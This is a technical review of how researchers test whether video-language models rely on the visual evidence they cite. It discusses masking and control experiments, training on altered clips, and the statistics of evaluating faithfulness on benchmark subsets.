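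Another possible explanation is that the models answered from the wording. When every frame was black, 29% of their correct answers on NExT-QA flipped, compared with 48% on *CLEVRER*, so they did use the NExT-QA videos less. But among the answers that flipped with black frames, hiding the cited boxes flipped just 4.5%, compared with 3.9% for the control. On *CLEVRER*, the figures were 12.4% and 5.7%.

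The yes-or-no format could also hide an effect, because four out of five NExT-QA judgements are about a wrong option, and a correct "no" seldom changes. For the correct options alone, the flip rates were 3.6% and 2.9%.

### Objects that stay in view

A better explanation is that hiding the cited box leaves the same object visible elsewhere in the video. The models saw 16 frames of each NExT-QA video. The detector found the named objects in 14 of them on average, but a citation usually covers only two. If a violin is visible in 14 frames, hiding it in two leaves 12 in which a model can recognise it.

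To remove the object completely, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the detector on all 16 frames and blacked out the named object wherever it appeared. This entity-track test, run on two of the models, flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. On the correct options alone, the rates were 18.0% and 7.6%. The larger mask accounts for part of the increase, since the control's flip rate also rose, from 2.1% to 5.5%. But the gap between the test and the control grew from 0.3 to 4.7 points, so the named objects matter more than the cited boxes suggest.

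Redundancy affects exact annotations too. On *CLEVRER*, hiding the annotated boxes flipped 14.4% of correct answers, while hiding the decisive object for the whole video flipped 56.3%. The control rate was nearly the same in both tests. Blacking out every frame flipped fewer answers (49%) than hiding the decisive object. With black frames, a model can only guess, and many of its guesses are right, whereas a scene with one object missing may point clearly to a wrong answer, such as that a collision never happened.

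A small gap for the cited boxes could therefore mean that the model doesn't use the cited box, or that it uses the box but finds the same content elsewhere when the box is black. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say they can't tell which is true from their tests, but they see some support for the second explanation. When the cited boxes were hidden, the models cited the same place again in only 14% to 17% of steps, compared with more than half under the control mask. They cited a different box in the same frame in about 70% of steps.

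That support is weak. If the first box was on the right object, the object is now hidden, so a new box in the same frame can't show it. If redundancy were the whole explanation, the gap should also grow as citations cover more of the frames where the object appears, but it did so in only one of five models.

The first reading is also plausible, because training gave the models little reason to rely on the boxes. The same steps appeared with both a correct and a wrong option, and 92 of the 100 training chains checked by hand only located and described objects. The entity-track test shows that the answers depend on the named objects, but it doesn't show whether the models needed the frames they cited.

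A model can also answer from a substitute that looks nothing like the hidden evidence. When the violin was hidden, the instrument-first model used the concert stage instead and gave the same answer. A small control mask on the wall wouldn't change its answer either, so the gap would be zero even though the model relied on the violin in the original clip.

One way to measure the effect of redundancy is to compare items that have substitutes with items that don't. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) does this for long documents, using masking experiments on 59 cases in which a fact appears in more than one place and 98 in which it appears only once. The control masks random lines of text with the same total area. A video version could compare objects that are visible for one second with objects that never leave the frame.

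### Keeping only part of the video

The reverse test hides everything except a chosen part and checks whether the answer survives. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, uses it to find small sets of frames from which an action classifier makes the same prediction as from the whole clip. The search adapts an earlier method for text, images and genetic data:

1. Start with all the frames. Find the one whose removal leaves the highest probability for the predicted action, and take it out.
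2. Repeat until no frames are left. The frames that went last are the most important.
3. Put frames back in reverse order until the probability is within 10% of its original value. These frames form a sufficient subset.
4. Set this subset aside and repeat the search on the remaining frames until they no longer support the prediction.

The condition in step 3 is

[P(whole clip) − P(subset)] / P(whole clip) ≤ 0.1.

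If the classifier gives "playing violin" a probability of 0.80 for the whole clip, a subset must reach at least 0.72. The method takes a lot of compute, since a 16-frame clip requires 135 runs of the model.

Many clips contained several subsets that had no frames in common and were each sufficient for the prediction. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of simple hand movements, V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 such subsets per clip and TimeSformer had 1.9. If a clip has three such subsets, none is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other two. A test that masks only one would therefore not flip the answer.

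Wijayasingha suggests that models with more sufficient subsets tend to perform better because they are more robust. V-JEPA 2 was more accurate than TimeSformer, at 67% compared with 48%, but it also received 16 frames per clip instead of eight. A clip with more frames can contain more separate subsets, so this comparison doesn't show that using more evidence made V-JEPA 2 more accurate.

The subsets can also help explain errors. In one clip, a person pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it back. V-JEPA 2 labelled this "stuffing something into something", and the subsets that supported that answer came mainly from the early frames. A subset that included the moment the person takes the object back raised the probability of the correct label from 0.09 to 0.91, so the model could use the decisive evidence, but the rest of the clip outweighed it.

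On UCF101, most sufficient subsets contained only one frame, which fits the other evidence that static cues are highly informative in that dataset.

*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) searches separately for important areas of the frame and important moments. For each, it measures how often the prediction stays the same when only the selected part is kept, and how often it changes when that part is removed. The results below are percentages for TSM, an action classifier. EPIC-Kitchens-55 is a collection of first-person cooking videos.

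| Dataset and selected part | Share selected | Prediction preserved by this part alone | Prediction changed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55, areas | 10.3 | 97 | 44 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55, moments | 24.5 | 98 | 62 |
| Something-Something v2, areas | 22.8 | 93 | 60 |
| Something-Something v2, moments | 22.1 | 13 | 62 |

In the first row, a tenth of the picture is nearly always sufficient for the prediction but necessary less than half the time, so the rest of the picture often supports the same prediction. In the last row, the selected moments are often necessary but seldom sufficient, as one would expect when an action can be recognised only from how it unfolds.

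On another dataset, the search kept an average of fewer than one of the eight frames for clips labelled "wash", while the classifier remained about 90% confident. Vasu and colleagues see this as a possible shortcut, since washing should involve movement.

### Masks as unfamiliar inputs

When a black rectangle covers part of a concert video, a model may answer wrongly because the picture is unlike ordinary training videos, not because it has lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues' *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* (2021) address this problem. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's controls give an idea of its size, since black boxes over 8.7% of the picture changed 5% to 6% of correct answers even when they avoided the named object.

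Subtracting the control removes this effect only if both masks are equally disruptive. A box that covers a violinist may follow her across the stage and hide parts of her face and arms, while a control box of the same area moves across an empty wall. The first box makes the video look much stranger.

Some papers use less conspicuous masks. Vasu and colleagues blur the hidden areas and replace hidden frames with copies of the nearest visible one. Wijayasingha also replaces frames with copies of their neighbours, and compares this method with using black frames. Black frames changed the classifier's output about three times as much as copies did on UCF101, and 1.8 times as much on Something-Something v2. Wijayasingha concludes that copies better preserve the model's normal behaviour. But copies may also restore some of the evidence, since neighbouring frames usually show the same objects. The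 smaller change could therefore come from a more natural input or from evidence that was still visible.

The same trade-off applies to blur, which can leave the sweep of a bow visible, and to generated content. Wijayasingha avoids generative models because they might reconstruct what the test is supposed to remove.

Testers could also train the model on masked videos so that masks are no longer unfamiliar. Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained a network on clips with the people masked, and it did much better on such clips than their ordinary network. But a model trained this way may have learned to use cues that the original ignored, so its score shows what information remains after masking, not what the original relied on.

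### What the control covers

The flip-rate gap also depends on what the control mask covers. *CLEVRER* scenes are sparse, so a random box usually covers empty table. A positive gap may then show only that objects matter more than the table, regardless of which object the model cites.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy checked this by separating the cases in which the control hit another object. Depending on the model, the control changed 4.8% to 10.5% of answers in those cases, compared with 1.4% to 3.5% when it covered only background. Four of the five models still had a gap of 3.4 to 8.3 points against the stricter control, so the objects those models cited affected their answers more than other objects did.

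For the fifth model, trained only on NExT-QA chains, the gap shrank from 3.0 to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Only 15% of its boxes matched the object it named. Its citations had looked relevant under the ordinary control because they covered some object, even if it was the wrong one.

NExT-QA has the opposite problem. Its cited boxes are large, and a random box of the same size overlaps them by almost 40% on average. The control therefore hides some of the evidence too, which makes the gap smaller. But even in the cases without any overlap, the gap was no more than 0.6 points. The entity-track result also held when most of the control boxes covered other objects, with a gap of 3.7 points for one model and 4.4 for the other.

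For a clip of a violinist on a stage, a good control would cover another visible object of similar size, such as a music stand, in the same frames. Covering part of the wall instead would test only whether the violin matters more than empty space. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the control regions in their pixelation test matched the evidence in size.

### The answer and the written reasoning

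Even a large gap for the cited boxes shows only that the answer depends on the pixels the written reasoning points to, not that the model reached its answer through that reasoning. Blacking out the violin could still change the answer even if the model settled on it before writing the steps.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found direct evidence that this dependence doesn't require written reasoning. They masked the annotated *CLEVRER* evidence for models that answer without writing reasoning steps. The untrained Qwen model had a gap of 6.3 points, and models trained on answers alone had gaps of about 7 points. Models that wrote reasoning chains had gaps of 6.2 to 9.4 points, so the two groups depend on the annotated evidence to a similar degree.

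The content of the chains also gives little reason to think the answers follow from them. One of the researchers read 100 chains for NExT-QA and judged whether the steps, if true, supported the model's verdict on the option. The steps supported the verdict in 63 chains, had no bearing on the option in 34, and supported the opposite verdict in three. They supported the verdict about as often when it was right (50 of 79) as when it was wrong (13 of 21).

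The citations were also less stable than the answers. When a control mask covered some other part of the picture, 96% to 98% of the NExT-QA answers stayed the same. Among those unchanged answers, the model cited the same box again in only about half of the steps.

*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masks regions of still images and scores changes in a model's reasoning separately from changes in its answer. Masking disrupted 79% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's reasoning steps and 96% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. A disrupted step shows that the reasoning text depends on the image, but the answer could depend on the image without depending on that reasoning.

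To test whether the answer depends on the model's written reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning and leave the video intact. For example, the tester could replace "the bow moves across the strings" with "the bow stays still" and let the model continue. If the model still answers "playing", that step did not determine the answer. If it switches to "posing", the answer responds to the written step, although a model may also follow an inserted sentence that it would never have written itself.

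## Whether higher scores after training or prompting show better evidence use

Researchers also use these tests as targets for improving models. Suppose a model labels a violinist on a baseball field "playing baseball", and after training on swapped clips it answers "playing violin". Any of three changes could explain the new answer, and each would raise the model's score on swapped clips. The model may make better use of the violin and the bow. It may have learned to ignore backgrounds, which helps on this clip but would make it worse at questions about the place. Or it may have learned to recognize the editing method and look for the figure with the cut edges.

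### Gains from looking at the wrong regions

Research on questions about still images ran into this problem early. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, pushed the model to base its answer on image regions that people had marked as important for the question. Both worked well on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions, so memorising them doesn't help. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

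| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Marked as important by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The reverse of what people marked | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The gain was eight or nine points whichever regions the model learned to use. Training with a simple penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% accuracy without any marked regions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the training worked by making the model less likely to give the common answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, and on VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

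Models trained on the right regions relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did. But even in these models, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate these methods. The models they studied receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture itself, and the detector often misses or misnames the object that matters, so only about a quarter of their test questions came with all the relevant information. On tests with changed common answers, a method called VisFIS raised accuracy by just 0.9 points in the usual setup. When they added the missing objects to the training data and tested only on questions with complete information, VisFIS raised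 accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%. Less precise guidance, which matched objects only by position, reached 66.4%, so part of the gain depended on using the right regions.

### Removing or replacing the background

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to reduce background errors in the SlowOnly classifier, using 50 of the Kinetics classes. The simplest was to black out everything except the person. Another processed the original and person-only clips in two parallel branches and merged them partway through. A third, weighted version learned how strongly to favour the person over the surroundings. They also trained the networks on extra clips in which the people were pasted onto random photographs of places. The figures are percentages.

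| Version of the classifier | Ordinary clips | Swapped clips: person's action | Swapped clips: background's action | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Person only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Two branches | 52.2 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Original, with pasted clips | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Two branches, with pasted clips | 39.7 | 24.3 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Weighted, with pasted clips | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

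The person-only network almost never predicted the background's action because its input excluded the background. With 50 classes, random errors alone would match that action about 2% of the time. The network was also equally accurate on ordinary and swapped clips, since both look the same once the background is gone. Removing a cue doesn't train the network to use the remaining evidence better. On the real footage of Mimetics, it classified only 19 more of the 713 clips correctly than the original network did.

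The two-branch network improved slightly on every test. On Mimetics, it got seven more clips right. It also has more parameters than the original, so a fairer baseline would be a two-branch network that receives the ordinary clip in both branches.

The pasted clips raised scores on the swap test for every network except the person-only one and lowered accuracy on ordinary clips for all of them. The weighted network then scored nearly the same as the person-only network, so it had probably learned to discard the background.

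Gains on the swap test did not reliably predict gains on real footage. After training with the pasted clips, the two-branch network named the person's action 11.5 points more often on swapped clips but only 1.3 points more often on the real footage in Mimetics. The original network gained 5.1 points on swapped clips and 3.4 on Mimetics. Both the training clips and the swap test contain pasted figures, so familiarity with pasting may explain part of the larger gain on the swap test.

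A flaw in the test can also let scores improve for the wrong reason. *ALBAR* (2025), which presents a training method against such biases, points out that the UCF101 version of SCUBA used rectangular boxes to cut people out. The boxes carried some of the original background into the new video, so a classifier that relied on the background could still score well. The researchers rebuilt the set by cutting people out along tight outlines and checked every video by hand.

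### Prompts tuned on swapped clips

Changing the prompt takes much less compute than retraining. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write prompts for GPT-4o mini over 20 rounds. After each round, GPT-4.1 received GPT-4o mini's scores on a quarter of the swapped clips and revised the prompt. The results below, in percent, come from the other three quarters.

| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action | Other |
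|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.1 | 51.4 | 9.5 |
| Neutral, each option starting "a video of a human" | 33.9 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| Handwritten, look only at the person | 40.9 | 47.0 | 12.1 |
| Handwritten, look only at the background | 35.8 | 53.0 | 11.2 |
| Best automated prompt | 46.7 | 41.6 | 11.8 |

The best automated prompt, an instruction to ignore where the video takes place, cut background errors by 9.85 points. This was the best of 20 results, and the average reduction was 5.9 points. Prompts with nearly the same meaning differed by as much as six points, so some of the gain may depend more on the wording than on the instruction.

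The second row shows why reducing background errors is a bad target on its own. These errors fell by almost five points, but the model also named the person's action less often because it chose unrelated options more often. GPT-4o mini also followed the instructions only weakly. When told to look only at the background, it named the background's action less than two points more often than with the neutral question. Zhou and colleagues tested the prompts only on swapped clips, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to real footage or how much the prompts hurt performance on ordinary clips.

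### Training on altered videos

Training on altered videos can teach a model to respond to a change instead of ignoring a cue. Huang and colleagues trained models on the real clips and edited copies in DualityVidQA. In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) generated short clips that start from the same frame but show different actions. Du and colleagues, who introduced DyBench, used mirrored and reversed clips in their method, CRPO. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) used a program to alter the speed, direction, order and other properties of public videos.

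| Training | Model | Test built in a similar way | Test built differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualityVidQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8 → 76.8 (own test pairs) | 26.8 → 32.6 (TOMATO) |
| CounterVid | InternVL3-9B | 53.8 → 74.0 (own test set) | 26.5 → 25.7 (VideoHallu) |
| CRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4 → 58.1 (DyBench pairs) | 27.8 → 36.0 (TimeBlind) |
| V-JEPA-LM | own model, 2B | 64.3 → 95.0 (six held-out sets) | 61.5 → 66.0 (average of 12 scores) |

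For DualityVidQA, the 24-point gain shrank to between one and six points on four general video benchmarks. On EventHallusion, which tests whether models report events that the video doesn't show, the gain was larger, from 33.5% to 61.3%. But the version trained only on edited clips also reached 57.5% on EventHallusion, even though it did worst on DualityVidQA's own test pairs, while a version trained on both real and edited clips scored only 49.0%. Some of the EventHallusion gain may therefore come from a general preference for unusual answers.

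Both videos in a CounterVid pair are synthetic, so a model can't tell them apart by spotting which one is synthetic. Training compares a right and a wrong answer for the same video, and a right and a wrong video for the same answer. The second comparison is meant to make the model respond to the video. However, the first alone raised InternVL3-9B's score to 72.0%, and adding the second raised it by only two more points.

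Results on outside tests were uneven. InternVL3-9B's score rose from 39.3% to 88.8% on VidHalluc's questions about the order of events, but fell from 76.7% to 69.5% on matching captions to videos in TempCompass. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that models may still use traces left by the video generator as shortcuts, and leave tests with other generators to future work.

CRPO uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and receives rewards for good answers. A text-only model first decides whether mirroring or reversing the clip would change the correct answer. If so, the video model earns a reward for giving any other answer to the altered clip. If not, as with a question about colour, it earns the reward for keeping its answer. Leaving out a small reward for the format, the formulas are

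reward on the original clip = c × (1 + 0.3 × average b)

reward on the altered clip = 0.5 × b × (1 + 0.3 × average c),

where c is 1 for a correct answer to the original and b is 1 for the expected response to the altered clip. Suppose six of eight answers to the original are correct, and four of eight answers change as expected. A correct answer then earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, and an expected change earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.61.

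A model could exploit this rule by detecting a reversed clip and giving a random different answer, but that wouldn't help with TimeBlind's filmed pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised the TimeBlind score from 27.8% to 30.5%, so 5.5 points of CRPO's 8.2-point gain came from the altered clips and the new rewards. DyBench's questions about the order of events use clips with rearranged segments, which CRPO never used in training. On these questions, CRPO raised pair accuracy from 59.7% to 70.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 66.3%.

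CRPO barely improved pair accuracy on questions about the direction of movement, raising it from 18.2% to 19.8%, even though training included mirrored clips. Familiarity with an edit was not enough for a high score on these questions.

V-JEPA-LM addresses cases where evidence reaches the language model but doesn't affect the answer. After ordinary training, the full model answered at chance when comparing the speeds of two clips, although a probe could read their relative speed from the video encoder with 87% accuracy. Kim and colleagues added altered clips to about 6% of the training samples. For speed, they showed two copies of a clip one above the other, with one playing faster, and asked how the speeds compared.

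The six held-out sets each change one thing, such as the speed ratio or the source of the clips, but keep the training generator's wording. Another set plays the fast and slow versions one after the other, a format that training never used for speed. Partway through training, a larger model scored 90.0% on it with the altered clips and 33.1% without them. Existing benchmarks provide more independent evidence. Accuracy on speed questions rose by 63 points on TOMATO and 22 on TempCompass. Accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed, so the model hadn't become better at answering everything.

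Kim and colleagues also intervened inside the trained model by removing eight components of the visual features that track speed. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% when they removed random components that carried the same share of the signal. This comparison is like masking the evidence in a video and then masking a control region of the same size, but it is done inside the model. The result is good evidence that the answers depend on speed, though it doesn't show whether a misleading background would change them.

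### Training a model to select its evidence

CREDiT, from a different group also led by a Du, trains a model to sort small patches of each frame into causal and non-causal sets. Du and colleagues combine the causal patches with random noise or with features from an unrelated video, and train the model to still give the correct answer. They do the same with the non-causal patches, but train the model to answer as if it had only the text. Two further penalties keep the two sets of patches statistically independent and the causal set small.

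On NExT-GQA, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66.1% to 70.4%. Training the added parts on correct answers alone gave 67.5% accuracy but only 6.1% grounded accuracy, compared with 27.9% for the full method, so the full method's selected patches match the annotated moments more often. But the mean IoU was 20.1%, slightly below the 21.1% for random spans. Du and colleagues attribute the low IoU to annotations that include frames of little relevance.

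The model scored 70.4% with only the patches it labeled causal and 32.2% with only the non-causal ones. This contrast is weak evidence of a correct split because the training directly rewards it. If a concert stage predicts "playing the violin" well enough, the model can label the stage causal and still meet every training goal. The penalty on large selections could lead it to keep the stage and drop the violin. CREDiT also improved accuracy on two sets of sports videos, but ordinary accuracy can rise when a model gets better at using any predictive cue, even a wrong one.

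### A held-out test for the three explanations

A test that separates the three explanations needs unedited footage, a misleading cue that training didn't target, and a question that must be answered from the background. The explanations predict different changes in accuracy for a model trained on swapped backgrounds.

| Filmed clip and question | Better use of evidence | Ignoring backgrounds | Familiarity with editing |
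|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist on a baseball field: what is she doing? | rises | rises | no change |
| Violinist in a baseball uniform, in a plain room: what is she doing? | rises | no change | no change |
| Violinist on a baseball field: where is she? | no fall | falls | no change |

Each of the first two clips should have a partner in which the same person, in the same clothes and place, throws a ball with the violin still in view. Scoring the clips in pairs then prevents a model from passing by always naming the violin. ARAS and TimeBlind cover parts of this design, but neither varies the place and a second misleading cue independently.

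The comparison also needs a control like the one Shrestha and colleagues used. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on the same videos, but with rewards tied to randomly chosen regions or changes. If it improves as much as the first copy, the gain didn't come from learning which evidence matters. Researchers should not use the test results to choose prompts or training settings, because picking the best of 20 versions on a test can raise the score by luck alone.

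## What a faithfulness subset can and cannot say about a whole benchmark

Marking evidence and making variants for thousands of videos takes too much work, so researchers usually test evidence use on part of a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 questions with five options each, and a model answers 70% of them correctly. For 300 of these questions, researchers also made a variant of the clip with the same person and objects in front of a plain background. The model scores 50% on this faithfulness subset, where it gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for both the original clip and the variant.

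The two scores cover different questions and follow different rules, so they don't show that 20 of the model's 70 points come from backgrounds. To separate these effects, researchers need the model's ordinary accuracy on the 300 original clips. If that is also 50%, the model kept every correct answer when the background changed, and the subset is harder than the rest of the benchmark. If it is 70%, or 210 correct answers, the model lost 60 of them when the background changed.

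### A random sample and a chosen one

If the researchers drew the 300 questions at random, the other 2,700 should give similar results. The best estimate is that the model would answer 1,500 of the 3,000 questions correctly on both versions, and that 29% of its correct answers (60 of 210 in the sample) would become wrong with a plain background.

If they chose the questions in some other way, we can infer very little about the rest from the subset alone. The model gave 2,100 − 210 = 1,890 correct answers outside the subset, and anywhere from none to all of them might stay correct on both versions. The share of the benchmark it would answer correctly on both versions is therefore between 150/3,000 = 5% and (150 + 1,890)/3,000 = 68%. Narrowing this range requires an argument that the chosen questions resemble the others, and the usual ways of choosing them make that doubtful.

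Annotators may prefer clear events, since a bow stroke is easier to mark in a close-up than in a crowded orchestra. The model probably also detects the stroke more easily in the close-up and relies less on the background, so the subset score would be higher than the score for the whole benchmark.

Choosing clips that are easy to segment has a less predictable effect. HAT, the toolkit that pastes people onto new backgrounds, uses only clips in which people are neither tiny nor large enough to fill the frame. This rule excludes clips of distant skiers, which a model may recognise mainly from the snow, but also close-ups with hardly any background.

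A third way to choose the subset is to keep the questions that a filter model gets wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advise against using a model to select or write test items, because the items then reflect that model's weaknesses. Similar models will score lower on these items than on the full benchmark. The filter can also hide reliance on backgrounds. Suppose the background gives away the answer to 1,200 of the 3,000 questions, and the filter removes all of these. Even if every correct answer in the subset stayed correct when the background changed, we would not know whether the model relied on the background for the 1,200 removed questions.

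The 70% ordinary accuracy on the subset is not enough to determine whether the subset's faithfulness results apply to the whole benchmark, because a model can reach the same accuracy on two sets of questions by using different cues.

A better procedure is to draw questions at random first and then try to annotate them all. Some will be impossible to annotate, but the researchers can count them. If they make variants for 240 of 300 questions, and the model answers 120 of these correctly on both versions, the score for the whole sample is between 120/300 = 40% and 180/300 = 60%, depending on how the model would do on the other 60. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, but the range is still much narrower than 5% to 68%.

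### Reweighting by question type

Researchers can correct a subset that contains the wrong mix of question types. Suppose the 300 questions include too many about counting.

| Question type | Share of the benchmark | Questions in the subset | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50% | 90 | 63 (70%) |
| Order of events | 30% | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Counting | 20% | 150 | 57 (38%) |

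The raw score is 150/300 = 50%. Weighting each type by its share of the benchmark gives

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 57.6%.

Reweighting corrects the mix of question types but not the choice of questions within each type. Suppose the 90 action questions all come from clips with one clearly visible person, while half of the benchmark's action clips show crowds, and the model would score only 30% on the crowd clips. Its true score would then be 50% on action questions and 47.6% on the whole benchmark. Reweighting would have moved the benchmark estimate from 50% to 57.6%, further from the true score.

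Reweighting cannot correct for a question type that is missing from the subset. If the subset had no counting questions, those questions could add anything from 0 to 20 points to the benchmark score. In practice, several annotated sets leave out questions whose evidence fills the whole video.

### What 300 answers can detect

Even a random sample gives only an approximate score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. For n independent questions and a score of p, the 95% interval is

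p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

With p = 0.5 and n = 300, the interval is 50% plus or minus 5.7 points, or about 1,330 to 1,670 of the 3,000 questions answered correctly on both versions. The reweighted score has a slightly wider interval, plus or minus 6.3 points, because half of its weight comes from only 90 questions.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. If 3 of 300 answers changed, it would give a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, while the Wilson interval would give 0.3% to 2.9%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software package that includes the Wilson method.

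Masking tests compare two masks on the same questions, so they need a paired analysis. Suppose researchers mask the 210 originals that the model answered correctly. Hiding the evidence alone flips 17 answers, and hiding the control area alone flips 6. The remaining answers flip under both masks or neither, so they can't show which mask has more effect. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for paired comparisons of this kind, uses only the 23 answers that differ. If the masks were equally harmful, these should split about evenly. The test statistic is

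(17 − 6)² / (17 + 6) = 5.3,

which is above the 3.84 required at the 5% level. The gap is 11/210 = 5.2 points, with an interval from about 0.8 to 9.7.

With so few differing answers, the p-value depends on the version of the test. The usual large-sample version gives 0.022, and the exact version gives 0.035. A compromise called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.023. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the large-sample and mid-p versions need about the same number of pairs to detect an effect, while the exact version needs more.

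Researchers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. Let b be the share of correct answers that flip only when the evidence is hidden, and c the share that flip only under the control. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

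| Flip only with evidence hidden | Flip only under the control | Gap | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 5 points | about 340 |
| 1.15% | 0.85% | 0.3 points | about 17,400 |

At 70% accuracy, 340 correct answers require about 490 questions. With the subset's 210 correct answers, a test would detect a true five-point gap only about 60% of the time, so the significant result above was partly luck. Even the whole benchmark is too small to detect the smaller gap reliably, because the model answers only 2,100 of its questions correctly.

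Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found a gap of 0.3 points on NExT-QA when they masked the boxes their models cited. The interval for each of the five models included or touched zero. When they pooled 20,666 correct answers, the interval was 0.1 to 0.5 points, which excludes zero, but a gap of that size is too small to matter much.

The reverse mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant gap as proof that no gap exists. To show that a gap is negligible, researchers should decide beforehand what size would be negligible, say two points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If 3% of 210 correct answers flip only under one mask and another 3% flip only under the other, the interval extends 3.3 points either side of zero, so the subset couldn't pass this check even if the masks were equally harmful.

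The same limits apply to rankings. If two models differ on 30% of the 300 subset questions, with only one of them getting credit on each, their scores must be about nine points apart for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. When Chandrahas reanalysed nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

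### Several questions about one video

The calculations so far assume that every question provides independent information. But suppose the 300 questions come from 100 videos with three questions each. If a video is dark or its background is unusually revealing, all three answers may go wrong together. With m questions per video and a correlation of ρ between their results, the interval is wider by a factor of

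√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

| Correlation within a video | Interval around 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 5.7 points |
| 0.5 | ± 8.0 points |
| 1 | ± 9.8 points |

In the last row, the three questions about a video always succeed or fail together, so the subset is worth only 100 questions.

Researchers can account for this without knowing the correlation by resampling whole videos. A program randomly draws 100 videos from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the score using all three questions for each video drawn. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Everything from one source clip should stay together during resampling, including both members of a matched pair and all edited versions.

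The correction can be large. Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy resampled whole questions, which keeps the yes-or-no judgements about each question together. But their 999 NExT-QA questions come from only 485 videos, so the confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow. The problem could be much worse for a set like *HERBench*, which has about 80 questions per video. For a fixed annotation budget, 300 videos with one question each usually give a more precise score than 100 videos with three questions each.

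### Cues that no variant changes

The variants in the invented subset change only the background. If the violinist wears a black concert dress in both versions, a model that recognises musicians by their clothes can answer both correctly. The 50% score therefore includes any answers based on the dress, and the test can't show how many there are.

Gardner and colleagues make the general argument with contrast sets. Experts take several items from an existing test and make small changes to each that usually alter the correct answer. One item pairs two photographs with the claim that two similarly coloured dogs in similar poses are face to face in one of them. To build its contrast set, the experts change the dogs to cats, change two to three, make the colours differ, or replace a photograph. A model is consistent on the set only if it answers every version correctly.

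The researchers built contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. They say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model doesn't follow the correct rule around that item, but a success doesn't show that it does, because nobody can write every possible variant.

In the invented case, adding a version with different clothes could only lower the 50% score or leave it unchanged, since an item must then pass three versions. The score is therefore the most that a more complete test of the same items could give. However, a lower score would not be due only to shortcuts, because each added version is also another chance for an ordinary error. A model that answers each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes 90% of items with two versions and 77% of items with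 five.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to make such changes to film reviews, turning a positive review negative or the reverse without unnecessary edits. When two people revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by about a quarter. A single variant therefore tests one of many ways to change an answer.

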